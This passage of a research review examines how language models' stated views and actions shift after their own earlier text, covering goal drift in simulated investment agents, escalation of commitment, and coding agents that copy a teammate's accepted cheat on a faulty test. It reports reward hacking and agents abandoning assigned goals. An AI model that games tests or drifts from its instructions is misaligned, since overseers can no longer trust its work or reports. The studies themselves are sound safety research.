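The first term on the right is the model's starting leaning, and the second is the evidence from the conversation. The evidence term grows more slowly than the number of exchanges, so the hundredth exchange adds less than the first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted equation predicted results not used in the fitting with an average correlation of 0.98.

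The same evidence therefore changes the probability most when the model is undecided. The "chosen" essay in the example multiplies the odds by 2.67, which raises a probability of 50% to 73% but raises 1% only to 2.6%. A model with a firm view should barely move after one essay, then change quickly once enough text has brought it close to even odds.

The equation may describe how models learn from context in general, so its close fit doesn't prove that the model represents a speaker. Any process that adds up evidence and turns the total into a probability would produce the same S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues also applied their approach to a task with no character in it, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news.

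### Inside a changing conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the shift in a model's internal activity. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with both possible answers and found a direction in its internal representations that separated true answers from false ones. To make sure this direction didn't simply track the expected reply, they also fitted it on conversations about "opposite day", in which the assistant had to give wrong answers.

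They then replayed a conversation, written by another model, in which the assistant talked about being conscious. The two kinds of answer to questions about consciousness swapped sides, so claims that the model had represented as false, such as that it has subjective experiences, now lay on the "true" side. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 86% to 36%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. After another conversation, in which the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god, accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

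A general drift in tone would probably have affected more than the topic under discussion. Two further results favour speaker inference more directly. When two copies of a model argued, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped back and forth with the speaker. Accumulated persuasion would not reverse so readily. When a user asked for a science fiction story and the assistant wrote one, the representations hardly moved, even though one story was about a conscious model that shared Gemma's name. This fits speaker inference because a story written on request is weak evidence of what its author thinks.

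The comparison with stories is inexact because a story and a conversation contain different sentences. An essay about Putin falls between the two, because someone requested it but it makes direct claims about the world. Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish that the direction they measured causes the model's answers.

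### Consistency learned from people or rewarded in training

People in novels, interviews and online arguments tend to defend what they have already said. A model trained on such text could learn to do the same without estimating what the speaker really thinks. Lehr doubts that this explains the choice effect, because researchers know of no evidence that language contains cognitive dissonance the way it contains biases about social groups. But training text also includes people justifying their choices and textbooks explaining why people do this, so a model could learn the pattern without finding dissonance in the associations between words.

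According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, training seems to produce human-like behaviour by default. That makes imitation plausible, but not every human-like answer comes from copying a human bias. GPT-4o's choice effect matches textbook descriptions more closely than it matches the behaviour of real students, so if the model is imitating something here, it is more likely to be the literature about people than their actual behaviour.

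Later training could also reward consistency directly. Human raters may prefer an assistant that doesn't contradict itself, and an agent that keeps reversing its decisions will finish fewer tasks. The evidence is indirect, because no experiment described so far has compared the same model before and after such training. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B internally marks messages in its own role, while two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture do not, so the difference must come from training. They suspect reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where a model has to tell its own records apart from everything else in the context window.

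However, a model can recognise its own messages without sticking to them. In Wang and Koch's dilemmas, attributing a position to the model affected GPT-5.4 much less than GPT-4o. If developers have rewarded consistency more over time, something else in training has outweighed it, at least when a single line of text attributes the position to the model.

### Three theories as scripts

In the simulations by Matyas and colleagues, Gemma 2 played invented people, some of whom followed a script based on a theory of how people's attitudes change. The simulations ran on Concordia, a software library in which a "game master", also a language model, describes what happens to the characters. Each character had a personality, childhood memories and a reason for signing up for the study.

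The Festinger script was the dissonance script described earlier, in which a character looks for conflicts among its attitudes, beliefs and actions and resolves any that matter. The Aronson script covered only conflicts between the character's actions and its view of itself as decent and competent, because the psychologist Elliot Aronson held that dissonance arises from these. The Bem script replaced the search for conflict with three questions: what kind of person am I, what kind of situation is this, and what would a person like me do here?

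In the peg-turning experiment, characters agreed to tell the next participant the task was enjoyable, for either $5 or $200. Characters in the control group only had to say how they had found it. In a 1975 experiment, researchers told people they had to eat a dead earthworm, made them wait ten minutes, and then unexpectedly gave them the option of measuring it instead. Most of the original participants ate the worm anyway. The table gives average enjoyment on a scale from −5 to +5 and the share of characters who ate the worm, with 50 simulations per condition.

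| | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | No script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, paid $5 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment, paid $200 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Enjoyment, control | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to have to | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm with a choice from the start | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

All three scripts reproduced the classic results, including in Brehm's experiment, where the chosen product's rating rose 1.18 to 1.55 points after a close choice, far more than without a script.

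In the experiments by Matyas and colleagues, characters without a script who had agreed to praise the peg task rated it 0.75 or 0.93 points higher than the control group did, with standard errors of only 0.12 to 0.14 on each average. The paper describes these characters as showing no attitude change in any experiment, but that holds only for the change the theories predict, since the characters didn't enjoy the pegs more after a small payment than after a large one. The word "enjoyable" in the request could have caused the higher ratings, as the tone explanation predicts, and so could the payment.

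The researchers had to intervene substantially to get the scripted results. At first, many characters didn't find the peg task boring because they treated it as meditation or an exercise in concentration, so the researchers inserted a memory that the character found it "tedious and somewhat boring". Other characters helped because the experimenter looked stressed, which made the size of the payment irrelevant, so the software repeatedly reminded them that $5 was very little. In the product experiment, characters distrusted corporations until they received a memory that the experimenter was trustworthy.

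Adjusting a simulation until it produces a result shows that such a simulation is possible, but not how often a model would behave that way without the adjustments. The instructions also supplied some of the psychology, since the Festinger script included the claim that people usually rationalise a completed action rather than reverse it. Scripts for three competing theories all succeeded, so their success doesn't favour any one of them. Matyas and colleagues present the work as a way to clarify theories, not as a study of what language models do by default. The early failures are better evidence of default behaviour, because a model playing a participant in a famous psychology experiment did not spontaneously behave like one. This is some evidence against the idea that models readily imitate human dissonance, though Gemma 2 is small and old, and a stronger model might imitate people better.

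### When is a shift a mistake?

Gemma's confidence in a latitude should not have risen after it saw its own earlier guess. Errors are harder to define when a model rates a politician after writing an essay on request. The essay might include facts that the model would otherwise have neglected. But the request determined which side those facts supported, so a model with the request in its context should account for the missing facts on the other side.

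People also change their beliefs to fit their actions. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that this can be a sensible way to learn, though it is usually seen as a mistake. People act partly from instinct, habit and social norms, which often contain useful information even though they don't work by weighing reasons. Someone who recoils from a snake by instinct may have no belief about snakes. If she asks what belief would have made recoiling reasonable, and adopts it, she concludes that snakes are dangerous. She can then use that belief in planning, for instance to keep her child away from long grass.

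Cushman describes the process as roughly Bayesian:

$$P(\text{belief}\mid\text{action})\propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{belief})\,P(\text{belief})$$

The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would also explain recoiling, but it is too improbable beforehand for her to adopt it. The process resembles Bem's self-perception, in which people try to work out why they acted, except that in Cushman's theory the belief had no part in causing the action. The explanation is therefore a fiction, though it may leave the person with a true belief. Dissonance theory is compatible with this because it describes the discomfort that drives the change, not what the change is good for.

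Rationalising is useful only if actions contain information that beliefs lack, and Cushman gives an example where it would do harm. Someone wants a cookie and knows that the cookies are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room by mistake. If she then decided that she never wanted one, or that the cookies are in the living room, she would only spread the error from her action to her beliefs.

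Stafford's reply to Cushman, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, objects that there may be less rationalisation to explain than Cushman assumes. This is worth taking seriously because Cushman cites Brehm's experiment and the studies of capuchin monkeys and patients with amnesia, all of which used the free-choice procedure that can produce a spread without any change of preference. The blind-choice experiment avoids that problem but creates another for his theory. A choice between two meaningless flashes contains no wisdom from instinct or habit, so people who then prefer the "chosen" holiday have learned nothing. Cushman can reply that a process which is useful on average will sometimes misfire, but that reply would be stronger with direct evidence that people who rationalise more go on to plan better. Rationalising may instead be useful because people who stand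 by what they have done are easier for others to predict and cooperate with.

To apply Cushman's test to a model, we can ask what information its earlier text contains. A model has good reason to trust a conclusion it reached through thousands of words of reasoning, even after that reasoning has dropped out of its context window, but not a single letter it produced without reasoning. An essay written on a user's orders reflects the user's wishes, so a model that adopted the essay's position would let the user's request shape its own opinions.

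The "chosen" essays about Putin also give no evidence of GPT-4o's opinion, because it always took the side the researchers hinted at, whatever its leaning. In the earlier example's terms, supporters and opponents would both have written the essay nearly 100% of the time, so the probability that the writer was a supporter should have stayed at 50%. A human writer who might have refused can reasonably infer their opinion from their choice, but GPT-4o would be wrong to do the same.

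### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The compliance rates in the speaker example suggest a direct test, which is to add a sentence to the free-choice prompt saying that almost every writer, whatever their opinion, chose the requested side. The choice effect should disappear if models infer opinions from choices, but stay the same if they continue a tone. Researchers could also repeat Bem's method by showing a model the request and the essay, presented as another writer's, and asking what that writer thinks. If speaker inference is right, these guesses should rise and fall with the model's ratings after its own essays across many different prompts.

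Deleting different parts of the conversation would test whether deference or tone shifts the model's ratings. If the model is trying to please the user, its rating should shift even when the essay is deleted and the request is kept. If tone matters, the essay should shift the rating even without the request, and a glowing essay should shift it more than a flat one with the same facts. A glowing essay might also raise the model's ratings of unrelated people.

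The model's starting opinion also matters. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, an article about how avatars influence their users' behaviour, describes a later compromise between the two classic theories, in which self-perception is thought to apply when people's attitudes are vague, and dissonance when their actions clearly contradict a definite view. The effect of an essay would therefore look like self-perception, or the Bayesian account, if it shifted undecided models most, and like dissonance if it shifted firmly opposed models most. Researchers would have to measure the shift in log-odds as well as in points, because a probability close to zero has little room to move.

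To find out whether later training creates the effect, researchers could run the same experiment on versions of a model saved before and after each training stage. Asking the model why its opinion changed would be much less useful. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests such explanations by removing a possible influence, such as a user's claim to be an expert, and checking whether the answer changes. For models without special training in identifying these influences, the explanations were inaccurate.

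The most promising method is to change the model's internal representation of who wrote the text while leaving the text itself alone. Li and colleagues found a small set of directions in which a model's representation of its own message differs from that of the same text in a user's message, and swapped the values between the two. In all seven set-ups they tested, this reduced the model's claims to have written its own message to at most 7% of answers. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message to some degree, though in the weakest case it closed only 9% of the gap. Models could still multiply and report the last number in the message, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

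The edits also changed behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message claimed to have picked the secret number. Models acted as the number's keeper when the message was their own and as the guesser when it was the user's. In every version of the game that worked, at least one of the edits moved them towards the other role. Li and colleagues didn't measure opinions, but someone could apply the same edit to a user's essay about Putin and then ask for a rating. If the rating moved further towards the essay, the ownership effect would have an internal cause that doesn't depend on the words of the prompt.

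Besides the label on a piece of text, a model's earlier internal activity may affect whether it treats the text as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models partly judge whether they meant to write something by checking it against that activity. When researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, the model usually disowned it, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if they had also planted the matching concept in its earlier activity. This ability was unreliable even in the best models. If it contributes to the ownership effect, though, essays that a model wrote should influence it more than identical essays pasted into its turn, and experiments that rely on pasted text will underestimate the effect.

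## Do stated values drift during long tasks and repeated commitments?

The conversations about Putin contained one essay and a few ratings. An agent, a model that works through a task using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, may write hundreds of messages and reread many of them before each new step. If a single essay can shift a model's answers, a long record of its own work might shift them further. However, most experiments on agents measure their behavior, and only a few measure their stated values.

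### How a record builds up

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds in which an agent answers a question by searching short documents. One question asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The route to the answer is through the curator's delegation. An agent that starts instead with the organizing committee finds Ilsa Kalvane, looks up her biography and ends at an unrelated organization. The software adds every search and its results to the context window, so by the eleventh step the agent is reading ten steps about the committee. Those steps imply that the committee was the right lead, though the agent never stated this.

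An agent's early decisions can return through plans, summaries and saved memories. Many agents write a plan and reread it as they work. When the context window fills up, some providers' software clears old tool results or replaces the history with a summary, as Christian and Mazor (2026) describe in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. A summary may keep a conclusion but lose the doubts about it. Some agents also save memories for later conversations, so a new conversation that opens with them is not a fresh context. *BeliefShift* (2026) points out that retrieving a user's old statement doesn't tell a model whether the user still believes it. The same applies to the model's own notes.

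### Debating, listening and reading

Geng and colleagues asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context window, and asked again. In the debate condition, two models defended the opposite answers they had given to moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds with a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. In two other conditions, models read and summarized a political text of up to 80,000 words, or researched it on the web, and answered 51 political questions. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed.

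| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
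| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

In a debate, writing arguments for its own side should strengthen a model's view if models persuade themselves, while reading the opponent's arguments should weaken it. A stated belief counts as changed only if the model switches to the other side, so GPT-5's 54.7% is the rate at which it adopted its opponent's position. This measure can't show whether a model became more confident in the side it argued.

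The persuasion condition comes closer to testing the effect of listening alone, although the listening model still wrote replies during the discussion. All five persuasion techniques changed more of GPT-5's answers (61% to 73%) than debating did, so having a side to defend may have made it somewhat less likely to change its answers. But all five changed fewer of DeepSeek's answers than debating did, and the other two models showed no clear pattern. A cleaner experiment would keep the opposing arguments fixed and vary only whether the model writes a defence of its own side.

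A more basic problem is that Geng and colleagues report no condition in which a model just answers the same question twice. They selected questions on which models disagreed, probably including some where a model's first answer could easily have gone the other way. If a model picks A 60% of the time and answers independently each time, its two answers will differ 48% of the time without any debate. Their significance tests for the reading task compare the share of changed answers with zero, but random changes alone would raise that share above zero.

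*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of confidence, includes the missing control for ordinary variation. The study asked each question once, then made four neutral requests to elaborate in the same conversation. It also asked each question five times in fresh contexts, and it counts as drift only variation greater than that across the fresh contexts.

Some of the changes in Geng and colleagues' reading task went strongly in one direction, so chance can't explain all of them. After Grok 4 read Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, its agreement ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 moved an average of 55 points away from its original positions. The results for progressive books are harder to interpret. After Marx's *Capital*, 27.5% of Grok's support-or-oppose answers changed, but on average its ratings did not move away from its original positions. Either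 opposite movements cancelled out or many of the changed answers were random.

The book's specific arguments may matter less than its overall outlook. Geng and colleagues blacked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each political question in three conservative works, and Grok still changed 90% of its answers on ten selected topics, the same as with the full text. This is consistent with a model continuing the tone of what it has read, or writing as the kind of speaker the text suggests. However, the relevant sentences alone changed 77% to 90% of the answers, so the arguments were nearly as effective without the rest of the book.

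Stated beliefs kept shifting with more text in some settings but not in others. During persuasion, they shifted mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew. With conservative texts, the shift generally increased between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, it appeared early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to shift. Web research had the smallest effect on stated beliefs. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

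The gap between stated beliefs and actions may partly reflect how the researchers interpreted the actions. In one task, the model played a border official deciding on an applicant without documents, and another model classified a refusal as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who followed the rules would refuse the applicant regardless of their own politics.

### Many small verdicts

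An agent that grades essays or moderates comments commits to many verdicts in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, forum comments and meals. The models saw each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which 90% of the verdicts were "yes" or 90% were "no". The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. Fifty exchanges had no more effect than five, and items on which a model had been undecided shifted about twice as much as the rest.

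Temkit describes the shift as a move towards the earlier verdicts, but under its definition, the negative average it reports would mean a move away from them. The size of the effect is therefore more certain than its direction. The experiment never attributes the same verdicts to another judge, so it can't show whether presenting them as the model's own mattered.

### Settling on an action

An agent may settle on an action well before it writes the decision down. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures when this happens in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a text-based map, reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model pick a direction. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which its preferred direction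 stayed the same.

Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after the preferred direction had changed six times on average. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning included an explicit choice, the preference had almost always settled before the choice was stated, typically 523 tokens earlier.

The model's reported beliefs hardly changed around the commitment. When the researchers asked it about the map, for example whether there was a wall to its left, 82.8% of its answers were right before the commitment and 83.0% afterwards. It became slightly surer, with its uncertainty falling from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, but barely more accurate, rather like Gemma when it could see its earlier answer. But this comparison covers only 45 decisions, and the model had always written more reasoning by the later point, which alone could have made it surer. These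 beliefs are also about walls and doors, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

Changes of plan seldom followed corrected beliefs either. In the decisions for which the researchers also had reports, the preferred direction changed 682 times. A report about the map changed from wrong to right or the reverse in only 14 of these cases.

The "belief-action gap" measures how poorly an action fits what the agent seems to believe and want. Okcu and colleagues used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability $q(s)$ it gave to each state $s$ of the game, and they used its moves to infer how much it valued each state, $g$. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to the state $s_a$, the gap is

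$$R=\max_{a'}\sum_s q(s)\,g(s_{a'})-\sum_s q(s)\,g(s_a)$$

If moving left has an expected value of 2.0 and the model moves up, which is worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so reasoning seems to make actions more consistent with beliefs and preferences. But the researchers inferred the values separately for the two stages. The values inferred before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the moves in unfamiliar states, when guessing would get 25%, and those inferred after it predicted 45.2%. Poorly estimated values can make a sensible move look inconsistent, so better estimates may explain part of the drop.

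Added text could still easily overturn a settled preference. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its confidence had been below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95%. Pasting in reasoning from a different decision also moved the model in that decision's direction, to which it gave a probability of 60% to 67%.

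### Drifting from an assigned goal

Goal drift is a change in an agent's behaviour away from the goal in its instructions, though a long record of pursuing one goal might also change what the agent says it wants. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues measured drift with a simulated investment fund. All the agents they tested tended to drift more when the task required adapting over a long period and other messages pushed against the goal. The researchers linked this to a growing tendency to repeat patterns deep in the context window.

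Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave the fund to newer models. The instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profit, while clients and news reports pressed for lower emissions. The drift score compares the money in stocks that serve the goal with the money in stocks that serve the other one:

$$\text{drift}=0.5-0.5\times\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

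GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but the drift scores of every newer model tested stayed at or very near zero. For comparison, an agent with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

The newer models did worse when they took over a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning generally identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the models except Qwen3-235B recovered much better from the equivalent situation in a simulated emergency room, so the effect of such a record depends on the task.

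Menon and colleagues expected models to stick especially closely to their own records. They let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude with reasoning. This shows that a model's own record can outweigh its instructions. It doesn't show that ownership is the reason, because no model in this test received the same record from another author. A model may also have taken 15 consistent steps as evidence of what the user wanted.

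In a version with a planned change of goal, some models adjusted only partly. They spent new money on the right stocks but kept the old ones, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget, including current holdings. An investor who does this may be reluctant to admit a mistake, but a model could equally have failed to work out what the new goal requires. GPT-5-mini also failed to follow the goal fully when given a vaguer prompt that didn't mention current holdings, and the clearer prompt fixed this.

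### Throwing good money after bad

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In the classic experiment, people invested most in a failing division of a company when they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave this task to OpenAI's o4-mini in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. In one condition, the model put $10 million into one of two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In the other condition, a predecessor had made the first investment.

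When the division chosen first had done badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made that choice itself and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Being responsible for the choice slightly reduced how much the model gave the failing division, the opposite of the human result. The selection problem in free-choice experiments can't easily explain this. The model presumably chose the division it preferred, whereas the predecessor's choice was random, so any remaining preference should have raised the $4.65 million figure.

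Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other settings. When two copies of the model decided as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In the last setting, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for twenty years, held stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce. It gave the division 69% of the money on average. The prompt gave the character several selfish reasons to support the division, and the model itself had made no earlier investment, so the result shows how the model plays such a character.

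Other experiments found little of the human pattern. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B showed essentially no sunk-cost effect under any wording, subject or assigned personality. The effect was zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 0.019 in the others. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a fishing game in which people tend to stick with a goal after a better one appears. Most of the models differed from the human average, and one, Centaur, switched goals too early.

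These tasks describe a past investment in a few sentences, while a working agent has the investment itself in its context window. Xiao and Yu therefore started agents with ten completed steps of fruitless searching and checked whether they moved to a more productive line. To make sure that any effect didn't come merely from a longer context, they gave other runs ten irrelevant steps of the same shape and length. If $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ are the rates of switching with no history, the neutral history and the dead end, then

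$$p_0-p_D=(p_0-p_N)+(p_N-p_D)$$

Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead end. Having any history therefore reduced switching by 13 points, and the dead end reduced it by another 63.5. Seven of the other eight models also switched less after the dead end than after the neutral history, but only by 4 to 17 points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference.

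Xiao and Yu then described identical fruitless steps either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. None of the models showed a detectable difference, and for Qwen3-Next the estimate was slightly lower switching, by 8 points, after the other assistant's work. Agents seem to switch less because of what the dead end contains, rather than because the effort was their own. The instructions may also contribute, since agents given a ready-made record were told to continue from where they had left off, which could mean continuing with the failed approach.

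Agents seemed less stuck when they had reached dead ends themselves than when a history of dead ends was pasted in. In an exploratory version with no pasted history, misleading early results led agents into fruitless searches. Many finished before they reached an ordinary page of results, but most of those that reached one changed strategy.

Persistence is sometimes the right choice. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, separates two errors: continuing after there is enough evidence that something is blocking a repair, and giving up while a repair is still possible. An experiment that counts only the first error could reward agents for quitting early.

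### A teammate's cheating and one's own

Agents increasingly read each other's work, so researchers can compare how an agent is influenced by a teammate's conduct and by its own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone and 94% after it saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

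In one experiment, Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's submission or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the teammate's cheat, and 72 of 84 (86%) repeated their own. Presenting the cheat as the agent's own therefore lowered the rate by about 14 points, but both rates are so high that the cheat's content clearly matters far more than its author. The cheat gives the agent a working method, and its acceptance suggests that the method is allowed. A teammate's success may be better evidence of what the group tolerates than the agent's own.

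Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time when both problems were in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Most agents that see an accepted cheat also cheat, so the 70% reflects both the teammate's influence and that of the agent's own earlier conduct. Researchers could separate the two by showing agents the cheat but having them submit honest code on the first problem.

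But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid didn't ask the agents whether they approved of cheating, so even the 70% figure doesn't show that their stated values had changed.

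### Asking a copy that hasn't seen the record

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard part of the record, but Christian and Mazor found that models follow such instructions badly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each model's answers with those it gave when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, from these "blind" answers. A distance of 1.34 means the odds of a "yes" were off by a factor of nearly four.

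| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what it would have said without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to make the models disregard the information moved their answers further from the blind ones. In self-blinding, a copy of the model reads only the redacted version in a fresh context, and the original model then sees the copy's answer. But this method brought the final answers closer to the blind ones than they had been with no instruction, and removed the significant bias for or against particular groups.

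The original model can still reject its copy's verdict. When GPT-4.1 judged disputes between a user and someone else, it accepted the blind copy's verdict 83% of the time if the verdict favoured the user and 76% if it didn't. In the decisions about race and gender, it consulted a copy in only 3% of cases without an instruction, and in 24% to 35% when told to ignore the information or imagine not knowing it. Some of its requests to the copy revealed the person's gender through a pronoun.

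Christian and Mazor didn't test earlier commitments, but their method could be adapted to do so. Software could give a fresh copy of the model the evidence an agent has collected, leave out the agent's plan and verdicts, and ask both the same question. If their answers differed consistently over repeated runs, something in the omitted text was influencing the agent. The agent shouldn't choose which evidence to share, because its selection might be biased.

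Vaid's results offer some support for starting afresh. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on the next problem in 39% of cases if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't, so most of the carry-over had disappeared. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, the models received the complete record, and many of them inherited the drift.

Instructions to look for contrary evidence require fewer resources, but their effects vary. Xiao and Yu tested one on agents that had started from a user's wrong guess. It raised accuracy by 30 points in GLM-5 and 23 in Qwen3-Next but lowered it by 10.5 in MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened more documents that contradicted the guess.

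Fresh copies take extra computing and time, and an agent that always started afresh would also lose commitments it ought to keep. For example, an agent that has promised to stay within a budget should still keep to it after 300 steps. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested an agent playing a puzzle game and found that removing its external store of commitments raised its rate of abandoning its goals from 0 to 100%, though this could be measured in only two runs. An agent could keep its plans and promises in the main record and send a fresh copy only the questions that call for a new judgment, such as whether the plan is still a good one.

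## Can training on a model's own output make a shift permanent?

A fresh context removes a shift only if the shift hasn't reached the model's weights. Developers often save conversations and fine-tune models on them, so a shifted answer can become a training example. The model might then give that answer even in conversations with no earlier commitment.

### The route into the weights

In the carbon tax example, a model rates the tax 4 in a fresh context but 6 after writing an essay in favour of it. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted in a similar way in the experiments by Lehr and colleagues. A developer could save thousands of such conversations, filter them for quality and cut them into short training examples that include the question and the rating but not the essay. Fine-tuning on these examples would make the model more likely to answer 6 when given only the question.

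The crucial step is removing the essay from the training example. If the essay stays, the model learns to answer 6 after writing such an essay, which it already does. A developer might remove it for ordinary reasons, such as the conversation being too long or software having replaced the early turns with a summary.

Filtering the training conversations can enlarge the shift. Suppose the model's stated view matches its essay in 60% of conversations, and the filter discards half of the rest because the contradiction looks like confusion. The share that matches rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%. If the essay had no effect and the view matched it only half the time, the same filter would still raise the share to 67%, so training on the filtered conversations could create a shift in a model that had none.

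Developers already do something similar on purpose. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, one model plays two parts: a "teacher" that sees a prompt and a "student" that does not. Training makes the student respond as though it had seen the prompt. In the version in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes a reply $y$ to a question $x$, and the teacher, which also sees the context $c$, assigns its own probabilities to that reply. Training then reduces the distance between the two:

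$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid c,x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is something the developer wants the model to absorb, such as a set of instructions. On the accidental route, $c$ would be the commitment.

### A worked case

The following numbers are only an illustration. A model prefers option A to option B 50% of the time, and a commitment to A raises this to 60%. The odds go from 1 to 1.5, a shift of 0.405 in log-odds. If each round of training fully absorbs the shift, and new commitments to A then add the same shift again, the preference after $n$ rounds is

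$$p_n=\frac{1.5^n}{1+1.5^n}$$

Now suppose that half of each round's data keeps the original 50% preference. The model then learns the average of 50% and the shifted preference:

$$p_{n+1}=\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{1.5\,p_n}{1+0.5\,p_n}$$

| Round | All data shifted | Half the data at the original 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 57% |
| 3 | 77% | 58% |
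| 5 | 88% | 59% |

With the mixed data, the preference settles at about 59%, however many rounds follow.

Both columns show what happens if every commitment favours A. That could happen if users keep asking for essays on one side, but a model that chooses for itself will sometimes choose B. If it prefers A 60% of the time and chooses accordingly, its preference for A will rise to 69% after it chooses A and fall to 50% after it chooses B. The average across its choices is 61.5%, so a round of training would add only 1.5 percentage points.

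### Honest answers from a dishonest prompt

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this route. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. They used a system prompt to urge the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the faulty one, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions.

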